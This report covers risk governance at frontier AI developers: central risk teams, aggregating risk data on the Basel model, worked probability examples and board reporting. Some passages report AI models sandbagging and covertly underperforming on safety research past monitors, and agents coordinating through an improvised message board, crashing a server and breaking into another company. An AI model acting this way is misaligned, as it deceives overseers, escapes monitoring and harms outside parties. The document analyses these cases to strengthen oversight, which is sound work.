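Of the companies Stelling and colleagues assessed, Nvidia scored highest for having a central risk function, at 50%. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia has separate risk management teams with the "authority and expertise to intervene" in development timelines, launch decisions and strategic planning. In a footnote to that sentence, they cite *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, a 2024 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

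That is a stronger power than most developers promise their risk staff, but the document doesn't explain who leads these teams, how many there are or what "intervene" allows them to do. The teams also don't appear in Nvidia's rules for approving products. Nvidia scores each model on its intended use, its capabilities and how far it acts without supervision, and the highest score sets the model's risk level, from 1 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, engineers only have to document their test results. At level 3, they also document safeguards, which are reviewed periodically. A level 4 model needs a detailed assessment and the approval of the business unit's leader. A level 5 model needs the approval of an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

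A team can bring a model down from level 5 to level 4 by testing it for a narrow use and technically restricting it to that use. This often makes the model safer, but it also moves the decision from the independent committee to the business unit's leader, who normally wants the product to launch. A central team should therefore check that the restriction holds.

Nvidia said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models. It defines these as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so a model that only matched the best would not count.

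### Naver's working group and safety centre

Under Naver's 2024 framework, the Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group decided which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee made the final decision. The working group therefore had a great deal of influence over what the directors knew, and the framework had no rule for what it had to pass on.

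The 2026 version adds an AI Safety Center with its own staff, which NAVER set up in March under its CRO, which at NAVER stands for Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. The centre shares the second of three layers with the working group. It guides and trains the teams that build and run services, and works with them on a company-wide process that reviews each service from planning until after launch and tracks how it uses AI. This is close to the central function that Stelling and colleagues had in mind when they scored the earlier framework at 25%.

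According to the new framework, the centre "maintains its independence" while supporting the service teams. The framework doesn't specify how this works, including who appoints the centre's head, whether the centre can delay a launch, or which disagreements reach the board.

### Automated reviews at Meta

Meta staff have reviewed the risks of its products for years, partly because of a 2012 agreement over personal information with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator. They mostly review ordinary products such as social media apps. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework for frontier models 0% for a central risk function. Still, Meta is a useful example of a large review organisation trying to work faster.

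In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* described internal documents about automating these reviews. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

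A Meta executive named Sherman later confirmed part of the story. According to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" from an AI system that listed risks and the fixes required before launch. Sherman described some of the automation as rules that people had written in advance, for instance on deleting data.

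In October, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer, told staff that the company would shrink its risk team and automate most manual assessments. He didn't say how many jobs would go, but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing The New York Times, reported that over 100 people lost their jobs. Most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit afterwards. People would still review high-risk or novel updates.

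Protti argued that automated reviews gave more accurate and reliable results. That is plausible for routine checks, since a tired reviewer may forget a rule that software always applies. The greater danger is that the system classifies a risky update as routine. It relies on a questionnaire that the product team fills in, and the team has the same temptation as the loan officers who changed their figures to avoid a second review.

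How well the later audits catch such mistakes depends on how many updates people check. Suppose the system labels 1,000 updates low-risk in a month and gets ten of them wrong. Auditors who check a random 50 have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If they check 200, the chance rises to about 89%. The audits happen after the updates have reached users, so this approach suits harms that a company can reverse and would be a bad way to approve a model that might help someone build a weapon.

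### Paperwork and lazy engineers

The usual complaint about central risk teams is that they bury engineers in forms and let them leave the thinking to someone else.

The first half of the complaint is often true, but a company can do a lot about it. If a company makes 200 product changes a month and each requires a two-hour form, the forms take 400 hours, the full-time work of about two and a half engineers. If 180 of those changes are minor and need only a five-minute check, the total falls to 55 hours. Nvidia's five levels work on this principle. BCG's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (2026) also recommends it, along with a shared record of past risks and the safeguards that worked, so that a new team doesn't have to start from nothing.

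Bain's *How Control Functions Can Enable AI Ambition at Scale* attributes much of the friction to executives who call in risk staff only for the final approval. BCG and Bain are consultancies that sell advice on such matters, and neither offers much evidence here, but a late objection would understandably annoy people more than an early one. However, reviewers who get involved early will find it harder to call a safeguard inadequate if they helped design it. A team with enough staff can have one person advise on the design and another review the result.

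A central risk team makes engineers lazier about risk if it writes the assessments itself, because the risk owner then only has to sign them. The team should require the risk owner to commit to an estimate first, and send back a poor assessment with questions instead of rewriting it. Nvidia lets engineering teams choose their own safeguards, with more oversight for riskier models. This probably keeps engineers more involved than a fixed checklist would, though two teams may protect against the same hazard in very different ways.

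Completed forms are becoming weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the risk, since an engineer can have a language model fill one in within a minute. For the most serious risks, the reviewer should ask the owner to explain the estimate in person and say what test result would change it. An owner who can't name such a result hasn't finished the assessment, even if the form looks complete.

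## Combining risk data from across the company

After a central risk team has questioned every owner about every estimate, it still needs to combine them, because some dangers become visible only when several estimates are considered together. Bankers call this risk data aggregation, which means collecting risk information from across a company and combining it into one consistent picture.

### What an AI company has to combine

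The risk register contains the owners' conclusions, but different teams hold the evidence behind them.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Example | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Evaluators | A model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks | Better prompts might have raised the score |
| Safeguard tests | Safeguards builders and outside testers | A filter stops 95% of dangerous biology questions | The testers may have missed the easiest way past it |
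| Security findings | Security staff | A former contractor's account still opens the model's files | Security staff may see only a threat to trade secrets |
| Misuse reports | Trust and safety | A customer asks how to grow a dangerous virus | They cover only the misuse that somebody noticed |
| Incidents | Whichever team was involved | A coding agent deletes a customer's database | Teams disagree about what counts as an incident |
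| Overdue fixes | Engineers | The monitor still doesn't cover the overnight machines | The list gives the delay but not the danger |
| Staff concerns | Managers and complaint channels | An evaluator thinks the tests were rushed | People who fear for their jobs keep quiet |

Suppose a customer gets past the biology filter by writing in Welsh, and trust and safety closes the account. The evaluators have never tested the filter in Welsh, and the engineers who promised to extend it to more languages are six weeks late. Each team would call its own problem minor, but together they mean that the filter fails in Welsh and nobody is about to fix it.

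Gathering risk data in one place creates a security risk, because a complete list of a company's weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. The central team should let only a few people see the full collection, and should remove names from staff concerns before anyone else reads them.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous something is, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks a filter stops. As in the sample register entry, an if-then rule connects their thresholds: if a model completes more than half of the hacking tasks, the filter must stop at least 95% of attacks.

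In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the threshold for a model's abilities, the threshold for its safeguards and the company's risk tolerance are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. Suppose a model that completes half the tasks would create a 20% chance per year of a severe attack without safeguards, and the company tolerates 1%. The safeguards then have to stop 95% of attacks. If the best available safeguards stop only 90%, the company has to limit the model's abilities to a level where the risk without safeguards is 10%. The framework treats this second case as the usual one, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and mainly have to limit what the model can do.

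The difficult step is connecting a test score to real-world harm. The framework suggests surveying experts in several rounds. For example, they could be asked which cybersecurity task a model would have to perform to raise by 10 percentage points a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into one of America's 500 largest listed companies. A test made up of such tasks would be easier to interpret than an ordinary benchmark, but it would still depend on the experts' opinions, and there are too few attacks of this kind to check those opinions.

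Developers have made less progress here than on governance. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that adopted the best practices found across the twelve companies they assessed would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while some methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet. Every company also scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the level it would compare its total risk against.

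### The Basel rules for risk data

Before the financial crisis, a bank might have lent to a company through one division, traded with it through another and guaranteed its debts through a third. If that company got into trouble, the bank needed to know quickly how much it could lose in total, but many banks could not work this out. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239, was a response to this failure. Eleven of its 14 principles are for banks and three are for their supervisors. Five of the principles for banks, on accuracy, completeness, timeliness, adaptability and governance, can each become a requirement for an AI company.

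Accuracy means that a bank controls its risk data as strictly as its accounts, automates most of the adding up and checks the results against the original records. The bank also needs a "dictionary", so that a term means the same thing in every division. AI companies need one too. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on one attempt in ten. One team reports a success rate of 10%. Another gives the model ten attempts, counts the task as solved if any of them works, and reports 65%. Both figures are correct, but a manager comparing them would think the second team had tested a far more dangerous model. An AI company should define such terms once and make every figure traceable to test logs that record the model version and the number of attempts.

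Completeness means including every exposure that could affect a decision, even those that do not appear on the balance sheet. An AI company could easily overlook models that the public never sees, such as one that only researchers use, an old version that a few customers still rely on, or a test version without safety training. The company should be able to sort its data by model, by safeguard and by where the model runs. The Basel principles also apply to work that a bank has outsourced, and an AI company should similarly include findings from outside evaluators and incidents at the cloud providers that host its models. The central team should identify and explain any gaps in the data.

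A bank must produce data faster for risks that can change faster. Its exposure to one large corporate borrower can become critical quickly, while its exposure to a large group of small customers usually changes more slowly. An AI company might update its list of overdue fixes weekly, its capability test results at each stage of training, and its record of stolen passwords within the hour. It would need all this data faster in a crisis, so it should practise producing it quickly. The Basel Committee wants banks to test routinely whether they can produce accurate reports on time, and supervisors may send them surprise questions with short deadlines.

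Adaptability is the ability to answer unexpected questions. A bank should be able to quickly add up what borrowers in any list of countries owe it as of a given date. The equivalent for an AI company might be to list, within a few hours, every product that relies on a filter somebody has just learned to defeat. New kinds of risk also require reorganizing old data. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model might help make a biological weapon using papers the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A central team that had recorded how much text the model received in each test could immediately pick out the tests relevant to this danger instead of starting again.

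Governance means that particular people are responsible for the quality of the data. At a bank, the business side has to make sure that staff enter data correctly and keep it current. The board and senior management approve the system, fund it and know what it leaves out. Independent data experts check that it works, separately from internal audit. An AI company could give one executive responsibility for risk data and have specialists in the central risk team check it. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to be able to hold back a new line of business until the bank can combine the risk data from it. An AI company could adopt a similar rule that prevented it from launching an agent until it could record the agent's incidents.

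The Basel expectation that banks use expert judgement in place of complete data only in exceptional cases would be unrealistic for AI. Frontier AI developers rely on judgement for nearly every estimate of catastrophic risk, because the catastrophes have not happened. They can still apply the accompanying rule and record how the experts reached their judgement, so that an independent reviewer can follow the reasoning. Such records make the estimates easier to examine but no more accurate.

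### Two banks out of 31

The world's most important banks had until January 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles for combining and reporting risk data. None fully complied at the end of 2018, according to an earlier edition of the committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. In the latest official count, which the committee published in November 2023, only two of 31 banks fully complied, based on assessments from 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023).

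Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, reports that none of the principles was fully in place at every bank. Kutler also cites the accounting firm PwC, which scored compliance from 1 (none) to 4 (full). The average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, which means that the banks had almost stopped improving. Full compliance is a demanding standard, though, and a bank that falls short may still combine most of its data well.

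Old and incompatible computer systems are part of the explanation. A bank that has bought other banks may keep the same customer under several names in several databases, and employees may copy figures between them by hand. The committee, quoted in Finadium's *BCBS warns on gaps in data aggregation and reporting practices*, also blamed low priority and too little ownership by boards and senior managers. The work also grew because banks needed more detailed and more frequent data, and many extended their programmes to new kinds of risk.

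In 2013 the committee had already warned that banks might put the work off as memories of the crisis faded, because the systems are expensive up front and may bring benefits only years later.

The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, describes banks that still struggle to trace data from its origin to its final use and to answer unexpected questions during a crisis. Some banks also face resistance to change and have divided responsibility for the data among too many people. The newsletter does not give a new count of the banks that comply with the principles.

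Progress in Europe is slow too. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and scores them on risk data and reporting. According to the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), the average score did not improve in 2025. Inspectors found weaknesses in data governance, computer systems and the accuracy of the data. Yet the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), its yearly review of 105 banks, shows their best average overall score since 2016. A bank can apparently do well for years with poor risk data, which helps explain why its managers don't hurry to fix it, but the weakness matters most when several things go wrong at once.

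An AI developer has some advantages over a bank. It is much younger, has fewer old systems to replace, and employs many people who are good with data. But it also changes its models and tools every few months, and it has had no crisis of its own to make the work seem urgent. It is probably easiest to agree on definitions and record-keeping before the company has dozens of products. The banks' experience also suggests that a data project is unlikely to achieve much if the board loses interest after approving it.

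The number of compliant banks does not show that compliance makes a bank safer. The Basel Committee believed the benefits would outweigh the costs, but testing this belief would require comparing losses at banks that combine their data well with losses at banks that do not.

### A theft changes the total

This example uses invented numbers to show what combining risk estimates can reveal. An AI company tolerates a 2% chance per year that its models cause severe harm. Three risk owners report estimates of 0.4% for biological misuse, 1.0% for cyber misuse and 0.3% for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it.

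The central team first works out the chance that none of these happens. If the risks are independent, so that one happening makes the others no more or less likely, it can multiply the three chances of avoiding harm:

0.996 × 0.99 × 0.997 = 0.9831

The chance of at least one severe harm is therefore 1 − 0.9831, or 1.69%. The company is within its tolerance.

The head of security has estimated a 2% chance that someone steals the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Thieves could then run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the company could not monitor how anyone used the stolen copy or cut off access to it. If the weights are stolen, the chance of biological misuse rises to 10% and the chance of cyber misuse to 20%.

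| | Weights safe (98% chance) | Weights stolen (2% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.4% | 10% |
| Cyber misuse | 1.0% | 20% |
| Loss of control | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| At least one of these | 1.69% | 28.2% |

The team weights each total by how likely that situation is:

0.98 × 1.69% + 0.02 × 28.2% = 2.22%

The company is now over its tolerance, although nobody has changed an earlier estimate. No single owner could have seen this, because the owners of biological and cyber misuse had assumed that the weights would stay inside the company. The head of security knew about the 2% but might reasonably have regarded theft as a commercial loss.

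The calculation also helps the company decide what to do. Cutting the chance of theft from 2% to 1% would bring the total down to 1.96%, just within tolerance. The head of security would have to pay for this from the security budget, but most of the benefit would appear in two other people's estimates, so someone with a view of the whole company has to argue for the spending.

Theft of the model's weights also makes two disasters more likely to happen together. If the weights are not stolen, the chance of severe biological and cyber misuse in the same year is about 1 in 25,000. When the team includes the possibility of theft, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,300. Two disasters at once could overwhelm a company's emergency plans, and probably a government's too.

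The central team can look for such links by asking each owner what has to stay true for their estimate to hold, and checking for repeated answers. Two risks might depend on the same monitor, the same cloud provider or the one employee who understands a filter. Nuclear engineers use a similar method called fault trees, which are diagrams that start from an accident and work backwards to its possible causes.

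### What goes wrong with the sum

The total of 2.22% is less precise than it looks because the estimates behind it are imprecise. The table below shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time while keeping the others fixed.

| Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 0.5% to 5% | 1.82% to 3.02% |
| Biological misuse after a theft | 2% to 30% | 2.09% to 2.54% |
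| Loss of control | 0.05% to 3% | 1.98% to 4.87% |

These ranges are also invented, but they are not unusually wide for events that have never happened. Loss of control had the smallest estimate of the three, yet uncertainty about it affects the total more than anything else in the table. The total is too uncertain for a company to conclude from an estimate of 2.22% that it is slightly over its 2% limit, and the company would do better to learn more about loss of control.

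Teams may also use different scales. If the evaluators report a 0.5% chance of harm for each release and the company releases four models a year, the yearly chance is almost 2%, so adding 0.5% to another team's yearly figure would understate the risk. A score such as 48 on Nvidia's hazard scale is not a probability and can't be combined with one arithmetically. One risk owner might also count any attack that costs $10 million as severe, while another counts only attacks that kill people. The Basel Committee lets banks express risks in different units, but a bank has to make clear how it calculated each figure.

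An average can hide a serious risk. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous questions in each of nine subjects but only 40% in the tenth, virology. Its average across the subjects is 93.1%, yet it would miss most of the dangerous questions asked by someone trying to make a virus. The central team should report the worst result next to any average.

Traffic-light ratings lose even more information. If green means a yearly chance below 1% and amber means 1% to 3%, a company with three green risks of 0.9% each has a 2.68% chance of at least one disaster in a year. A company with one amber risk of 1.1% and two green risks of 0.1% each has a 1.30% chance. A director who saw only the colours would worry more about the second company, although the first has about twice the risk. Colours also encourage risk owners to argue an estimate down from 1.05% to 0.95%, a small change that turns the rating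 from amber to green. They are useful for showing whether a fix is on time, since no one needs to add those ratings up.

Even a careful total leaves out any risk that nobody has listed. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. One remedy is open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers. But the central team cannot estimate the probability of risks that those testers have not yet found, and should say so next to the total.

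### Scenarios and ranges

Given all these problems, the central team would usually do better to report a few scenarios with ranges than one total. For the invented company, the most important scenario might read as follows:

*Thieves copy the weights of our newest model, remove its safeguards and sell access to it. We put the chance this year at between 0.5% and 5%. If it happened, severe cyber misuse would become about 20 times as likely and severe biological misuse about 25 times as likely. Two of the security fixes that would make theft harder are overdue.*

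Readers can challenge specific parts of the scenario. The head of security can dispute the range, an expert on crime can ask who would buy access, and the chief executive can ask why the fixes are late. They would have much less to question if they saw only a total of 2.22%. The scenario also includes facts that have no probability attached, such as the overdue fixes, which the calculation would leave out.

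The Basel Committee accepts that scenarios and models are approximations, but it expects banks to set standards for how reliable they must be. It also wants banks to report forecasts as well as past figures. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* allows AI developers to state their risk tolerance as a described event with a maximum probability. A developer that does this could compare a scenario directly with its tolerance.

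A good argument for keeping a single total is that a range can fall on both sides of the tolerance. If the range is 1.8% to 3.0% and the tolerance is 2%, a chief executive who wants to launch can point to the lower end. The company can prevent this by deciding beforehand which figure counts, for instance by treating the tolerance as breached whenever the upper end exceeds it. But then owners have a reason to report ranges that are too narrow.

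The central team can check whether risk owners are overconfident by also asking them for ranges on frequent, minor events, such as how many times users will get past a filter next month. If an owner is 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the right number. An owner whose ranges contain the right number only half the time is overconfident, and the team should widen that person's ranges for rare disasters. The check is imperfect, since someone can be good at predicting filter failures and poor at predicting catastrophes.

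The team should still calculate the total, because trying to add up the risks exposed the problem with theft. But it shouldn't let a launch depend on whether the total is 1.9% or 2.2%.

### When the owners choose the tests

Combining data carefully doesn't help if the data is misleading, and risk owners have a lot of influence over what the central team receives. They normally choose which tests to run, when to run them and what counts as a pass. Suppose the warning threshold on a capability test is 60, and an owner tries five versions of the test and gets scores of 44, 52, 58, 63 and 66. The owner can truthfully report any of the first three scores and stay below the threshold. An owner acting in good faith might also decide, after seeing the results, that the two highest scores came from badly designed versions of the test.

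If every owner slightly understates their risk, the errors add up when the team combines the figures. In the stolen-weights example, the total without theft was 1.69%. If each of the three owners had reported half the true risk, the real total would be about 3.4%.

The central team can reduce the problem by requiring owners to register a test before running it and to report every run. It can also choose some of the tests itself and look for disagreement between sources that should agree, such as a filter that stops 99% of attacks in the owner's tests while misuse reports keep coming in. The thresholds should leave some room for error. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities might appear unexpectedly, but a margin would also partly offset the owners' optimism.

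### When an AI system produces the evidence

AI systems now do part of the safety work. A model might write test questions, grade another model's answers, try to get past a filter, monitor coding agents or summarise a month of incidents for the central team. This lets companies run far more tests than people could manage.

Banks are also trying out AI to combine risk data, but the Basel Committee says this use is still at an early stage and that the results depend on data quality. AI developers have a further problem, because the system producing the evidence might be the one being tested, or a closely related one. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might sandbag, meaning that it conceals dangerous abilities during a test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without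 saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

The harm from such underperformance depends on the task. If a model builds a poor filter, a good test should expose the weakness. If it does a poor job of attacking the filter, the filter looks stronger than it is, and the risk in the company's figures is too low. The same happens if a model holds back in a capability test or overlooks suspicious behaviour while monitoring an agent.

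Suppose the owner of biological misuse in the invented example estimated the risk at 0.4% by starting from an 8% chance without safeguards and a filter that stops 95% of attacks. The central team would have no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but the 95% comes from attacks carried out by an AI system. When skilled people try, the filter stops only 80% of their attacks. This raises the estimate for biological misuse to 1.6%, four times the earlier figure, and the combined risk to 2.88%, even without any theft.

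The central risk team should record which evidence came from an AI system, which model produced it and who checked it, so that the team can quickly find every affected estimate if a model later proves unreliable. Banks have found it hard to trace data from its origin to its final use, and an AI company will find it harder still if one model summarises a second model's grading of a third.

The company should also avoid using the same model to do and check a piece of work, since a fault in the model could affect both. As with the stolen weights, one cause could lead to several failures. A model from another developer is a better checker, though models trained on similar data may miss some of the same problems. For the most severe risks, skilled people should repeat a sample of the work without seeing the model's results, concentrating on the tests where an error would make the company look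 safer.

People are too slow and expensive to repeat all the work that models do. Where nobody has checked a model's work, the central team should widen the range around the estimate, mostly upwards. This gives the owner a reason to pay for a check, because a good result would let the team narrow the range again.

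## Reporting risk to senior management and the board

Once the central risk team has combined its estimates, it has to report them to senior managers, who must act on the risks, and to directors, who must judge whether the managers are acting well. The directors have to make that judgment while seeing the company only a few times a year.

### Two reports on one problem

Suppose that in October the monitor for coding agents still doesn't cover the machines that run overnight, although the head of research promised to fix this by September 30. The report to senior management should list the machines, name the engineers who could install the monitor, and suggest a precaution for tonight, such as keeping agents off those machines. The report might cover forty such problems, most of which will be forgotten within a month.

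The directors need to know that the central team puts the risk at 6.5% a year against a tolerance of 3%, that the head of research still puts it at 2%, and that agents have kept running in the meantime. Then they can ask the chief executive why. They don't need a list of machines, but they should see patterns across items. Managers can handle one late fix. If one division is late with eleven of its fourteen fixes, the directors should ask whether its head takes them seriously.

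A shortened management report would serve the board badly, because shortening usually removes the explanations and leaves the ratings. Under the Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data and reporting, reports should contain a larger share of explanation the higher they go in a bank. The principles also make the board responsible for deciding what it wants reported and for telling managers when the reports fall short.

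### The board report

A frontier AI developer could send its directors about ten pages every quarter, with the evidence in appendices that any director can open. At three minutes a page, directors could read the report in half an hour, compared with five hours for a hundred pages.

| Part | Contents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | What the directors have to approve or reject | 1 |
| Severe risks | Up to five scenarios with ranges, beside the tolerance the board approved | 3 |
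| Changes | Every test, assumption or threshold that changed, and its effect on the figures | 1 |
| Late fixes | Each overdue fix for a severe risk, and how often its deadline has moved | 1 |
| Disagreements | Each unresolved or overruled objection, with the reply | 2 |
| Incidents | What went wrong, including near misses | 1 |
| Coming up | Training runs, launches and new internal uses before the next report | ½ |
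| Gaps | What the team could not check, and why | ½ |

The page on changes would alert directors to something like Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about its depositors, which lowered its risk figure. Directors who saw only the lower figure would have thought the bank's risk was falling.

Disagreements should appear in the words of the people who disagreed, with dates. For the overnight machines, the entry might read:

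*Central risk team, October 3: agents should not run on these machines until the monitor covers them. Head of research, October 5: that would delay the next training run by two weeks, and no attempt has succeeded. Chief executive, October 8: agents may continue until October 31.*

"Management and the risk team have discussed the monitoring of overnight jobs" would also be true, but a director could learn nothing from it.

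The executive risk officer should sign the report and decide what it contains. Managers could see it three days early, correct factual errors and attach comments, but they could not delete or reword anything. Lawyers have a legitimate reason to worry about the wording, because a candid report might become evidence in a lawsuit. The officer should consider their advice but make the final decision. If the officer agrees to present something orally rather than in writing, the report should still list the subject so that directors know to ask about it. Each year, internal audit could compare a few drafts with the final versions to check whether anyone is softening the reports.

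### Events that can't wait for the next report

Three months is a long time at a company that releases several models a year. The officer could add a two-page update before each major launch, and send a one-page notice to the chief executive and the chair of the board risk committee within 24 hours when:

- someone may have stolen a model's weights
- an AI agent reaches a system or uses a channel that its task did not allow
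- a model crosses a danger threshold before the required safeguards are ready
- someone defeats a safeguard that a released model depends on
- an executive overrules a written objection about a severe risk
- the executive risk officer resigns, or someone proposes to remove them

These triggers are facts that a junior employee could recognise. People often don't notice that an event is serious, so a rule requiring staff to report "serious" events would miss some.

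Not For Private Gain (2026), a report critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the events that led to OpenAI's agents attacking another company, Hugging Face. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

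The second trigger above would have applied in May, whatever the team thought of the message board. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its directors heard about any of these events before the company disclosed them on July 21. The incident section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for notifying "appropriate internal teams" and, where necessary, outside authorities. The section doesn't mention directors, though OpenAI's more detailed response plan may.

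Factual triggers will cause false alarms. If agents stray from their tasks harmlessly twenty times a month, directors will soon stop reading the notices. The officer could combine events of the same kind into a weekly count, provided that someone outside the team running the agents decides which events belong together.

### Who the risk officer reports to

An evaluator's concern may have to pass through a team leader, the head of research and the chief executive before it reaches the board. If each person, including the evaluator, passes on 80% of serious concerns, only 41% reach the board. On the same assumption, 64% would reach it through a second route, from the evaluator to the risk officer to the board. If both routes are open and fail independently, the board hears about 79%.

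The reporting routes won't be fully independent, because an evaluator who is afraid to speak will tell neither the team leader nor the risk officer. Korbak and two colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety committee only after the company had dismissed them. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had already been talking to board members and senior executives about work on keeping models' reasoning monitorable, and believed he had their support. This informal access to directors evidently gave him little protection.

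An officer who reports only to the chief executive has to persuade only one person, who can act at once. But the chief executive then also controls everything the board hears. Even an honest chief executive may prefer to wait until a fix is ready and present the problem and the solution together, when it is too late for the directors to influence the decision. The officer will also learn which subjects irritate the chief executive and begin to leave them out.

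If the risk officer reports only to the board, information is filtered lower in the company, before it reaches the officer. Product managers may come to see the officer as an informer, stop inviting the officer to early discussions and answer questions as narrowly as they can. The officer would be free to tell the directors everything but would know much less. The chief executive, who could fix most problems fastest, might also be the last to hear of them.

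Risk officers at banks usually report to both the chief executive and the board, and the Federal Reserve requires this of large American banks. However, the officer may negotiate with the chief executive first and then give the board a milder version. Sending both the same document largely prevents this. Regular private meetings between the officer and the directors also help, especially if the directors ask the same questions every time, because a question like "Did anyone ask you to change this report?" doesn't sound like an accusation when directors ask it every quarter.

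The bank study by Aebi and colleagues included too few banks with each kind of reporting line to show which is better, so the case for a double line rests mainly on this reasoning.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Many American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts have made board reporting a legal duty. The leading case concerned Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting information to them. A director can breach this duty by making no attempt to set up a system, or by consciously ignoring the one that exists.

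For years shareholders almost never won claims that a board had failed in its duty of oversight. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that duty more demanding. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals, and managers had received alarming test results. But according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and it did not accept general board discussion of operations as a substitute for a board-level system to monitor safety.

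In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors to proceed after two 737 Max crashes. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety and heard about safety mostly when managers chose to raise it. A board that hears about AI risk only when the chief executive brings it up would be in much the same position.

The *McDonald's* decision of 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information within their own area and report warning signs upward. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. By this reasoning, an executive risk officer or head of research who kept quiet about a dangerous test result could be sued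 personally. Both therefore have a reason to record such a result and report it upward.

Delaware's rules leave large gaps in protection against AI catastrophes, though. Directors are liable only for bad faith, so a poor reporting system that they honestly believed in would usually pass. The successful cases involved breaking the law or neglecting safety in a regulated industry. In 2009, the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for misjudging business risk after shareholders sued them over mortgage losses. A lawful launch that exceeds a company's own risk tolerance might count as the same kind of misjudgement. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so a member of the public harmed by a model can't use them.

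### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to write a Risk Report every three to six months on all its released models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's directors receive the report, and the public can read it with some redactions. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss whether certain past decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable, which few companies do in writing.

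Internal experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive it with feedback from staff who looked for weaknesses in it. Attaching the feedback is probably the best part of the process, because directors can check whether the report addresses the criticisms. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so many people could notice if the directors were ever given a milder version.

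Anthropic also updates the board every quarter on reports that someone may have broken the policy, including those an investigation did not confirm. Directors can therefore spot a sudden rise in reports even if managers dismiss each one.

The timing of the reports is weaker because they come out on a fixed schedule, so a model may be in public use for months before a full report covers it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also has 30 days to publish one after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

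The board and the Trust must approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks. That case is well chosen, since a company could use this argument to excuse almost anything. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument played a major role, and the executives who made the decision have an interest in saying it didn't. GovAI suggests a simpler rule: the board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. It thinks this would increase accountability with fairly little effort.

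Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to order an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. The outside reviewers get a report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the directors may have finished with the report before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review come first.

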